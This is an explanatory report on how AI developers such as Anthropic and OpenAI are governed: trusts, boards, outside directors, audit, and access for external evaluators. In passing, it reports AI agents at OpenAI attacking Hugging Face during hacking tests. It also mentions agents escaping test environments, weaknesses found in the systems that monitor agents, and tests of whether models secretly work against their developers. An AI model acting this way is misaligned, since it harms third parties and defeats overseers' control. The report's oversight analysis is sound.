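The employees would vote through another special class of stock, Class E, which gives them no financial stake and lets them vote only on certain matters. Before the listing, CNA described it as a planned tie-breaker. According to thezvi, employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so one who pledged $20 million of stock would have about ten times as many votes as one who pledged $2 million.

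This gives the most generous employees the most influence, and they may care more about the mission than their colleagues do. But an employee who has pledged shares to fight malaria can still do more good if the share price is high. Staff who admire the founders may also support them whatever happens to the price. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote over their board in 2023 and had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and also vote.

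Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers would also make it harder for the outside directors to delay a model. Google and Amazon own shares without ordinary votes, but Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's computing services and $110 billion on Amazon's. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its computing contracts and has to pay regardless of how much it uses. If the outside directors held back a profitable model for six months, Anthropic would still have to make those payments, and the founders could seriously argue that the delay threatened the company. The directors would be in a stronger position if they had set aside money for such a delay before Anthropic signed the contracts.

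### How independent is the trust?

The founders helped choose the first trustees. This is less of a concern now that most of those trustees have left, but it still matters because people tend to choose successors who resemble them.

Cuéllar's move from the trust to a senior job at Anthropic is more worrying. There is no public evidence that he treated the company leniently as a trustee. But trustees who can expect well-paid jobs at the company they oversee have something to gain from pleasing its managers, even though they own no shares. Anthropic could reduce this risk by barring trustees from working there for several years after they leave the trust.

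The trustees are also limited by what they know, because they have even less direct access to the test results than the outside directors do. Their right to advance notice lets them learn that the board is about to act, but not whether a safety test was badly designed. They could ask for more detail, as Stubbs is used to doing with scientific evidence, but they would first have to suspect that something was missing.

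Kingston thought the trustees represented foreign policy and economic disruption well, but were weaker on the danger of losing control of AI systems. He said this before Stubbs joined, but Stubbs is a physicist rather than a specialist in AI safety. Kingston also noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book that warns of human extinction from superhuman AI. The trustees' main job is to choose good directors, which does not require knowing how to train a model. A former central banker may be very good at judging whether somebody can resist political and commercial pressure, but trustees without technical knowledge could find it hard to tell whether a candidate understands the risks.

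### Is it better if others can overrule the trust?

Soon after Anthropic announced the trust, a post called *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that the company had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. A supermajority of shareholders could change the trust, and Anthropic had not published all the terms. The post also suggested that shareholders might use their right to enforce the trust's agreement against the trust. According to the later post about the charter, an independent person considered this right a normal feature of Delaware law that would matter only if the trustees broke their own rules, but the post's author remained suspicious.

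Fried sees the power to overrule the trust as an advantage. In June 2026, when a supermajority of investors could still end the trust and remove its directors, he told Gioino that this "kill switch" made the arrangement workable. He argued that guardians who know that others can remove them will push the company towards its mission but avoid extreme decisions. In his view, OpenAI's directors in 2023 had no such restraint and ended up with less influence over safety than they started with.

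This is a good argument for small and medium-sized disputes. If the trust's directors wanted a two-week delay for more tests, the founders would probably accept it rather than start a public fight over the charter. But the mission may matter most when a safe decision is extremely expensive, which is also when the founders and employees would have the strongest reasons to use their power. The same restraint would prevent a decision to destroy most of the company's value, whether the decision was foolish or wise.

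The trust can still be useful in such a case. The founders would need time to gather votes, persuade employees and probably explain themselves in public. A dangerous model might stay unreleased for weeks while regulators and journalists learned why the outside directors objected. The trust's supporters want some delay, although Fried complained that the need for the trust's agreement could "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

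Fried later said the changes before the listing had "watered down" the trust's authority, although he did not think they had fundamentally altered how Anthropic is governed. Investors do not seem to have worried much about the trust. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told DT Next that investment managers had called him for months before the listing but asked few questions about the company's governance. They may have concluded that the trust would rarely cost them money, or they may have been more interested in Anthropic's growth.

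During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at his company, according to TIME. That is too confident a claim about the present board, because the trust's four directors might be able to dismiss Amodei if they all agreed, and the staff might then revolt as OpenAI's did. The founders' votes and the employees' special stock make such a conflict easier to settle within the rules, but also make the founders more likely to win.

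There is no public record of the trust's directors outvoting the founders. They may have influenced many decisions in private, or agreed with the founders from the start, or preferred not to risk a fight. Fried thought other companies might copy the design if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

### Did the outside directors help delay Anthropic's next model?

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Both decisions were probably costly, and new shareholders were watching closely.

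No available source shows that the board or the trust took part in either decision. The safety and risk committee may have asked for the delay, the full board may have approved it, or the directors may only have heard about it from Amodei. Amodei announced the delay himself, and there is no sign that anybody had to overrule him. The delay is therefore better evidence about the founders' willingness to slow down than about the outside directors' power.

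The decision was also surprising given Anthropic's recent policies. In February 2026, the company had dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, criticised that change in a statement the day before the listing. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

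Anthropic's board has to approve changes to its safety policy, so if the company followed its procedure, the directors agreed to drop the commitment in February. The trust gained its majority two months later, and a board with more of the trust's directors might have voted differently. But without the commitment, outside directors who want a longer pause can no longer ask the founders to keep a written promise. Anthropic could clarify the outside directors' role in the November delay by publishing when it told the safety and risk committee, what the committee recommended and whether the board voted.

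## Do outside directors improve decisions at other companies?

Companies with more outside directors do not generally earn higher profits or share returns. Boards that monitor closely do seem better at some tasks, such as replacing a chief executive after poor results. Outside directors may also help most at companies that are easy for strangers to understand, though the evidence is disputed.

Researchers have only a handful of AI developers' boards to study, compared with thousands of boards in other industries. But nearly all of the studies measure gains to shareholders, which can differ greatly from benefits to the public. Most also count only independent directors, so they leave out other outsiders, such as former employees and suppliers.

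### Why a simple comparison misleads

*The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) was the first large study to follow American companies over a long period. It measured a board's independence as the proportion of independent directors minus the proportion of insiders. A board of ten with seven independent directors, two insiders and one outsider with business ties to the company would score 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Companies with higher scores did not perform better. Unprofitable companies tended to make their boards more independent, but Bhagat and Black found no evidence that this helped them.

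Struggling companies add outside directors, so a simple comparison of companies can make useful directors look harmful. Suppose companies earning 4% a year on their assets add outsiders, who raise the figure to 5%, while companies earning 8% leave their boards alone. A researcher who then compared the two groups would find that the companies with more outsiders earned three percentage points less, even though the outsiders had raised their return by one point.

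Following the same companies over time helps, but a struggling company often changes its strategy and its managers along with its board. Atanasov and Black, in *Shock-Based Causal Inference in Corporate Finance and Accounting Research*, identified 863 studies from 2001 to 2011 that linked corporate governance to companies' value or other characteristics. Only a small minority had a convincing way to separate cause from effect. Assigning directors to companies at random would be the best way, but no company would allow it. The nearest substitute is a law that forces some companies but not others to change their boards.

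### When the law changed the boards

The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act required every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq then required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on their boards.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used these rules to test whether the effect of outsiders depends on how hard it is to learn about the company. An early draft, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), explains the design. About 36% of the companies in the sample did not meet the audit committee rule in 2000, two years before it became law, so most of them would have to change their boards. The researchers made their estimates in two steps:

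1. They used each company's compliance in 2000 to predict how much its proportion of independent directors would rise by 2005.
2. They compared the predicted rise with the change in the company's performance over the same years.

The prediction leaves out changes that a company made for its own reasons, such as a bad year. This works only if, without the rule, the companies that did not yet meet it would have developed much like those that already did.

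The researchers could not directly observe how much outsiders knew, so they used the forecasts of financial analysts, who also study companies from outside. They treated a company as hard to learn about if few analysts followed it, if the analysts disagreed about its future earnings, or if their forecasts were wrong. They combined the three measures into an index, *c*, from 0 (easy) to 1 (hard).

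The published article contained two technical errors, which its authors later acknowledged. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2023), in *How important is corporate governance?*, reproduced the corrected estimates, which cover between 805 and 905 companies depending on the measure of performance. For a company in the middle of the index, failing the rule in 2000 predicted a rise in independent directors about 12 percentage points greater than at companies that already complied. If *d* is the rise in percentage points, the estimated effect on the company's profit as a percentage of its assets is

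(0.234 − 0.507*c*) × *d*.

A higher share of independent directors therefore raises profit if *c* is below about 0.46 and reduces it if *c* is higher. The table applies the corrected estimates to a board of ten that replaces one insider with an independent director, which raises the independent share by 10 percentage points.

| Cost of learning about the company (*c*) | Profit as a percentage of assets | Market value relative to assets | Average monthly share return |
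|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +1.1 points | +3% | +0.34 points |
| 0.50 | −0.2 points | −3.5% | +0.05 points |
| 0.75 | −1.5 points | −10% | −0.24 points |

The gains and losses roughly cancel out in the middle of the index, which could explain why earlier researchers found no overall effect. The pattern also fits the formal models in which outsiders should control a board only if they can learn enough to use that control well. Duchin and colleagues found that companies seem to understand this, because those that were hard to learn about tended to have fewer outsiders, though the difference was only about three percentage points in the 2007 draft.

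The effects are suspiciously large. An extra 0.34 points a month adds up to more than 20% over five years, which is a lot for one new director among ten to achieve. The estimates for share returns were statistically strong, but those for profit met only a loose standard of significance.

### Does the result hold up?

*The Trouble with Instruments* (Atanasov and Black, 2021) challenged the assumption that the two groups of companies were comparable, finding that they differed before the law and were already developing differently. When Atanasov and Black restricted the comparison to similar companies, compliance in 2000 no longer reliably predicted how much a board would change, and the second step of the method cannot work without that prediction. Duchin and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this criticism in 2015, but Atanasov and Black maintained it in their published article.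 Their result shows only that this change in the law may be unable to reveal the effect of outsiders, not that outsiders have no effect.

Gow and colleagues also tested the same data with a machine-learning model. If the law changed boards and the new boards changed performance, knowing which companies had to change their boards should help predict how they performed. The researchers trained the model to predict each company's results with and without that information. Including it reduced the error in predicting market value by only 0.4%, and about one in five randomly shuffled versions of the information did at least as well. Including it did not improve the predictions of profit or share returns. With only about 900 companies, the test could easily miss a modest effect, but it should probably have detected effects as large as those in the table.

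The same researchers tried to predict companies' results between 2001 and 2016 from more than a hundred features of their governance, including executives' pay, defences against takeovers and the make-up of the board. One test predicted profit as a percentage of assets a year ahead. Guessing the average for every company gave a typical error of 18.1 percentage points in 2015. Using information about the board reduced the error to 16.2 points, while using only the company's size and latest profit reduced it to 8.5. Adding the governance features to ordinary facts about a company rarely improved the predictions significantly. The main exception was credit ratings, perhaps because the agency that issues them already considers governance.

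Donald Bowen's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) compares companies that had to replace directors to satisfy the 2002 reforms with companies that could keep the same people because the new definition of independence reclassified them as independent. The companies that kept their directors did significantly better afterwards and devoted a 28.3% larger fraction of their investment to research and acquisitions. Bowen concluded that the departing directors had valuable knowledge of their companies.

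This comparison avoids one weakness of the other design, because every company in it failed the old test of independence. But at the companies that changed directors, some of the loss may have come from the new directors' inexperience, which would fade, rather than from their independence. Bowen's result also suggests that a company can satisfy an independence rule without changing who influences its decisions.

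### Financial analysts do not measure AI safety

The index used by Duchin and colleagues measures how well analysts can forecast a company's earnings. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily imply that outside directors do harm at AI developers, even though the technology is hard for outsiders to understand. Now that Anthropic is listed, it may soon have dozens of analysts who predict its revenue accurately and know almost nothing about its safety tests. It would then count as easy to learn about, although its outside directors might still find its most important risks very hard to judge. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so the index could not measure it in the same way.

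The more general idea, that outsiders need information that is easy to get if they are to make good decisions, probably does carry over. Companies can also make information easier to get. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* found that the gap between what insiders and outsiders knew changed at companies that a new regulation had forced to add independent directors. This suggests that managers can adjust how much they disclose to suit the directors they have. An AI developer's board might therefore gain more from demanding clear safety reports than from giving up seats to people who already understand the models.

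### Strict boards and new inventions

Directors can also spend so much time checking managers that they stop helping them. *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2010) studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, from 1998 to 2006. It classed a board as monitoring intensively if most of its independent directors served on at least two of the audit, executive pay and nominations committees.

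These boards were better at monitoring. They were more likely to replace the chief executive after weak financial results, gave executives less excess pay and oversaw more reliable accounts. But their companies made worse acquisitions, spent less on research and produced lower-quality patents. The stock market valued these companies less highly relative to their assets, which suggests that the harm outweighed the benefits for shareholders on average. The harm was greatest at companies that needed a lot of advice.

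Faleye and colleagues attributed the fall in innovation to the chief executive's fear of blame. Experiments often fail, so a chief executive who does not expect the board's support may choose safer projects. The explanation is plausible, but companies choose their own committee members, and a board might start monitoring more intensively because it already distrusts the managers or thinks their research is wasteful.

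For an AI developer with a public mission, less innovation could be good or bad. If a strict board discouraged managers from building a dangerous model, shareholders might lose while the public gained. If it discouraged long-term safety research, which also fails often, shareholders and the public might both lose. A researcher looking only at research spending and patents could not tell these cases apart. A board that reacts quickly to poor profits also won't necessarily react to poor safety test results.

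The finding about busy directors is more directly relevant. In September 2026 Anthropic had only four outside directors to serve on its audit, compensation and nominating committees and a committee on safety and risk. Most of them could easily end up on two or more, which would leave them little time to advise managers. A larger board could divide the work among more people.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

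*Co-opted Boards*, by Coles, Daniel and Naveen, measured the share of a company's directors who were appointed after its chief executive took office, and who may therefore feel loyal to that executive. On boards with more of these "co-opted" directors, the chief executive's job depended less on the company's performance. The chief executive was also paid more, but the pay was no more closely tied to results, and the company invested more.

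The researchers then counted only independent directors who had joined before the chief executive. This count was a better indicator of how well a board monitored than the usual count of all independent directors. A board of ten with eight independent directors might therefore provide little oversight if seven of the eight joined after the chief executive. But successful chief executives tend to keep their jobs longer and outlast the directors who were there before them, so it is hard to tell whether co-opted directors protect chief executives or whether successful chief executives need less protection.

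OpenAI's 2023 board fits the pattern. Two of the three outsiders who dismissed Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, had joined in 2018, before he became chief executive. D'Angelo is the only one of the nine current directors who joined before Altman took the job. By this measure, the current board should be much less likely to dismiss Altman.

The date a director joined is only a rough substitute for knowing who chose the director and who can remove them, as Anthropic's board shows. Dario Amodei has led the company since it began, so every outside director counts as co-opted. Yet the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected at least two of them and can replace them without his consent. OpenAI's directors are harder to classify, because Altman had some say in choosing the first of them but could not choose freely.

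Co-opted directors may also have advantages. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* found that they promoted innovation, apparently because managers worried less about losing their jobs if a project failed. This agrees with the finding that strict boards discourage experiments. Whether innovation is an advantage at an AI developer depends on what the managers want to build.

### Why expert directors did not keep banks safe

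Banks are a useful comparison for AI developers because their failures can harm people who have no vote in their decisions. In 2012, Erkens, Hung and Matos published a study of 296 financial firms in 30 countries during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Firms with more independent boards had worse share returns. The study linked these returns to the boards' decisions to raise more new capital once the crisis began. It linked greater risk-taking before the crisis to large institutional investors, such as pension funds, rather than to independent boards.

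Those decisions may have been responsible ones. When a bank sells new shares at crisis prices, its existing shareholders give up part of their stake at a low price, while its lenders become safer. This would count as a failure of the board in a study that measured only share returns, but someone who wanted to keep the bank from collapsing might consider it a success. An AI developer that delayed a dangerous model could likewise look badly governed to its investors.

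In 2014, Minton, Taillard and Williamson reported that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and performed worse during it. The study cannot show that the experts caused the risk-taking, because a bank that planned to expand into complicated investments had good reason to appoint people who understood them.

Even so, directors who understand a risk perfectly may still approve it if somebody else will bear most of the loss. Consider an invented bank with assets of 100, of which 95 is borrowed and 5 belongs to shareholders. A new kind of lending has a 90% chance of earning 3 and a 10% chance of losing 40. On average it loses money:

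0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 40 = −1.3.

But the shareholders cannot lose more than their 5, so on average they gain:

0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = +2.2.

Lenders, or the taxpayers who rescue them, would bear the other 35 of the loss. A financial expert loyal to shareholders would work this out and vote for the lending. A director who did not understand the lending might vote against it out of suspicion, which would be better for the public.

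Technical experts on an AI developer's board could make the same calculation about a profitable model whose worst accidents would mainly hurt other people. Their knowledge would help the public only if they gave enough weight to those people's safety. The safety rule in OpenAI's agreement with California is meant to make its directors do that.

### Boeing's missing safety reports

Boeing shows how a board of outsiders can fail on safety without intending to take a risk. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The chief executive was the only insider on the board. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, arguing that they had neglected their duty to oversee aircraft safety.

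Delaware's courts set out this duty in the Caremark case of 1996. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps them informed about the company's central risks, and they must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. In 2019, the state's Supreme Court applied the duty to food safety in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The duty is quite weak, because directors who make an honest effort are not liable just because they did it badly. The judge in the Boeing case called such claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" on which to win, according to Mondaq (2021).

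The shareholders nevertheless won the first stage of *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), in which Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery had to assume that their factual allegations were true. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss the subject regularly, and that managers had no routine for reporting safety problems to it. According to The D&O Diary (2021), the court found that the directors might have breached their duty by failing to set up a way to oversee safety before the first crash and by ignoring warning signs between the two crashes.

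The judge let the claims against the directors proceed but dismissed those against the company's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Officers would normally know far more about a dangerous aircraft than part-time directors, but the directors could not plead ignorance if they had never arranged to be told. In their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that the court had seen only part of the record and said they were confident that the full evidence would support them. The parties settled before a trial could test this, and the directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million.

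Better reports might not have prevented the crashes, because managers could have described the aircraft's flight-control software as safe and the directors could have believed them. But a regular safety discussion would at least have given the directors a reason to ask, after the first crash, why the company should keep the aircraft flying. Boeing created a board committee for aerospace safety in August 2019, after both crashes.

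The need for such a channel applies to AI developers better than most of the findings about profit do, because it does not depend on share prices and directors in any industry can miss a danger that nobody has to report. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees on safety, so their directors have avoided Boeing's most basic mistake. They could still miss or ignore warning signs, like those that came before the attack on Hugging Face. A committee that waits for managers to choose what to report might learn of a danger as late as Boeing's directors did. A board could reduce that risk by requiring staff to report certain events directly to it, such as an AI agent escaping its test environment, even if managers don't consider them serious.

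Lawsuits are unlikely to enforce much more than this. On 13 August 2026, the same judge, by then on Delaware's Supreme Court, dismissed in full a later oversight suit against Boeing's current and former directors and employees, and emphasised how much courts defer to directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Shareholders who bring such suits are also trying to recover the company's losses, not the public's. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, so there was a lot to recover. If an AI model harmed many people but cost its developer little, shareholders would have much less reason to sue.

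## How can a board gain operating knowledge without losing independence?

Outside directors can learn more about an AI developer without becoming insiders if other people investigate it for them. This works best if the board chooses the investigators and receives their full reports. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in the autumn of 2026 to let outside researchers examine their work closely. But the companies chose the researchers, and public accounts of the agreements do not mention reports to the boards.

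The table compares this method with five others.

| Method | What the board gains | Who controls the information | Cost to independence | Where companies have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical experts as directors | Better questions about test results | Managers | Ties to other researchers and developers | OpenAI |
| Full-time directors with their own staff | Its own analysis of the company | The directors' staff | A salary and daily contact with managers | Companies owned by private equity firms |
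| Private reports from employees | News of problems that managers leave out | The employees who speak up | Little | OpenAI and, in part, Anthropic |
| Internal audit | Checks on whether safety rules work | The auditors | The auditors are employees | Banks and other large companies |
| Directors elected by employees | Knowledge of daily work | The elected directors | Jobs, and often shares, at the company | Germany |
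| Outside evaluators | Tests and reviews by outsiders | The evaluators, within the company's limits | The company chooses them and grants access | Anthropic and OpenAI |

### Directors with more expertise or more time

An expert director can often recognise a weak test. Suppose managers report that a new model failed in all 50 attempts to break into a computer system. The result might reassure a former diplomat, but an AI researcher would ask whether the model had realised it was being tested, and whether a skilled hacker could have got better results from it. OpenAI has two such researchers, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, on its Foundation's board, but they still see mostly the results that managers report. Expertise does not necessarily make directors cautious either, since banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before 2008.

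In *Board 3.0* (2019), Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon, law professors at Columbia University, proposed that large companies add a few directors with time to study the company's strategy in depth, supported by analysts who worked for them and not for the chief executive. Private equity firms, which buy companies to improve and resell them, already run boards roughly this way. A director who worked 1,800 hours a year would spend 45 times as long on the job as one who only attended 40 hours of meetings.

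Gilson and Gordon designed these boards to serve shareholders, and wanted to pay the new directors largely in shares. A developer with a public mission would have to pay its directors a fixed salary to keep them financially disinterested. But a full-time director who has given up other work may fear losing the seat. A single long term that neither managers nor investors could cut short would reduce that fear.

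No leading AI developer is known to have tried this. OpenAI's Foundation could come close, because its agreement with California entitles it to staff from the company free of charge. But the Foundation would probably do better to hire its own analysts, because employees on loan from the company would expect to return to managers who control their careers.

### Hearing from staff

Employees often know about a problem before managers decide whether to tell the board, but developers' written promises to employees who speak up vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic 90% on this point because staff could report breaches of its safety policy anonymously and the company promised to protect them from retaliation. OpenAI got 25% because its safety framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise such protection.

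Even at Anthropic, the reports went to an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the policy, reports about that officer's own conduct were to be forwarded to directors. A director might therefore never have heard about a breach the officer considered minor.

SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least every three months, but withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it.

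A board can also ask for information without waiting for a complaint. The New York Stock Exchange requires a listed company's audit committee to meet the company's auditors regularly without managers present. A safety committee could meet the company's safety testers in the same way. If the meetings were routine, nobody would have to explain why they were talking to a director. That might have helped the OpenAI executives who were afraid to complain about Sam Altman before October 2023.

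Directors still have to check what they hear, which OpenAI's board did too little of before it dismissed Altman.

### An internal audit team

Internal auditors could do that checking. Many large companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups. The teams that build and run products manage the risks they create, and risk specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors then check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report directly to the board. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that AI developers should adopt this arrangement, and that the auditors could also serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

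OpenAI's trouble with its AI agents in 2026 shows how an audit team might help. In June, staff advised against stopping the hacking tests. An auditor who reviewed that advice could have asked who had the authority to decide, and told the Safety and Security Committee about it before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

The auditors are employees, so their independence depends on who can dismiss them. If the board appoints the chief auditor, sets the team's budget and must approve any dismissal, the chief executive cannot easily punish the team for an unwelcome report. Schuett acknowledged that senior managers can still capture an audit team, and that audits slow a company down and are only as good as the auditors. An AI developer would need auditors who understand its models, and its audit team would have to compete with its research teams to hire them.

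### What developers have promised their boards

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored how fully twelve developers' published policies committed them to several kinds of oversight. The table shows five of them.

| Developer | Board committee on risk | Internal audit | External audit | Channels for staff concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 75% | 90% |
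| G42, an Emirati company | 10% or less | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% | 10% | 75% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 75% |

Naver, a South Korean internet company, was the only other developer to give a board committee a clear role. Its policy leaves final decisions about risk to the board or its risk committee, and it also scored 90%.

None of the five developers in the table scored well on everything. OpenAI's directors had the strongest formal role, but the company had not promised an audit team to tell them when to act. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures made its models safe.

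These gaps should be easier to close than the technical ones. A developer that copied the best policy on every point of risk governance would score 75%, while the median score was 20%. The researchers suggested that developers could borrow governance practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power, whereas some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Some scores are also out of date. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and has since created a safety and risk committee, which would probably raise its score for the board. OpenAI still uses the same framework, but its 2025 agreements with two states strengthened its committee's powers.

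### Directors elected by employees

A German company has a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. Employees generally elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 workers and half at those with more than 2,000. Shareholders keep the final say at the larger companies because they can choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie.

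An employee-elected director is an insider but does not owe the seat to the chief executive. German law also forbids companies to penalise employee-elected directors for their work on the board. These directors can tell the rest of the board how a new policy works in practice, so the board does not have to rely on a manager's summary.

Economists have mostly studied how employee directors affect wages and profits. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining studied a legal change that removed the one-third requirement for companies formed as stock corporations after August 1994. They compared these companies with slightly older ones that had to keep their employee directors. They found no effect on wages, and the companies with employee directors invested at least as much as the others.

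The evidence on how employee directors affect share prices is mixed. In 2004, Gorton and Schmid reported that companies where employees held half the board seats were worth 31% less on the stock market than those where they held a third. In 2006, Fauver and Fuerst found that a moderate number of employee directors raised a company's value, especially in industries that needed a lot of coordination.

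None of these studies measured safety, and Volkswagen's case is discouraging. Employees' representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board in 2015, when American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. The representatives' presence does not seem to have brought the cheating to the board's attention.

Staff at AI developers also often own valuable shares, unlike most German factory workers. An engineer elected to OpenAI's board could have warned the other directors in 2023 that the staff would revolt, but would probably have voted to keep Altman. If employees elected an observer instead of a director, the board could get much of the same information without giving up a vote.

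### METR's access to Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, almost the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

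METR's evaluators at Anthropic cannot see customers' data, communications with lawyers or the design of the models. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic may share details of a model's design where the stakes justify it. METR keeps the evaluators' work from its other researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects.

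METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what it removed. Press accounts of the arrangement do not mention a right to delay METR's reports.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle level for evaluators who would see more than SecureBio and publish without approval, but would have less access than METR.

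*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. A few weeks earlier, Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic said the sources' account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

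The companies have some reason to be cautious about giving outside evaluators access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with access to several developers' secrets would be a valuable target.

Redactions can remove important findings. In autumn 2026, METR reported that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. It warned that the published version left out some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow the research down.

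Directors have a duty to protect their company's confidential information, so the need to keep trade secrets from competitors is not a good reason to withhold findings from the board. Anthropic's safety and risk committee could therefore ask for METR's unredacted reports. It is not publicly known whether the committee receives them.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its findings. A regular report to the board would give those findings to people who could overrule the managers.

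METR's earlier work suggests such reports would be worth reading. METR's *Updates* describes how a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, got a similar result at OpenAI, also after three weeks. A part-time director could not have found these weaknesses alone, but could easily ask managers whether they had fixed them.

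### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Altman also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, the company signed more limited agreements with four organisations. The table draws on ITPro and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | A team of six for four months, with access only to approved employees |
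| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

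OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to OpenAI's announcement, the company can also ask the assessors to delay publication.

Apollo's team cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI chooses which employees the team may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains.

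An employee who fears managers is unlikely to take a concern to assessors on those terms. OpenAI's directors can talk to that employee without asking managers for permission, so the board's own channels remain important.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the radio station that only two of the four organisations seemed able to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. METR had also asked to analyse OpenAI's internal incidents, citing the attack on Hugging Face as an example, but its first assessment covers only the training run.

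In thezvi's view, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policy. An outside director would particularly want to know this, because the committee assumes in most of its decisions that staff have followed the policy. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence model releases.

### Auditors under the White House accord

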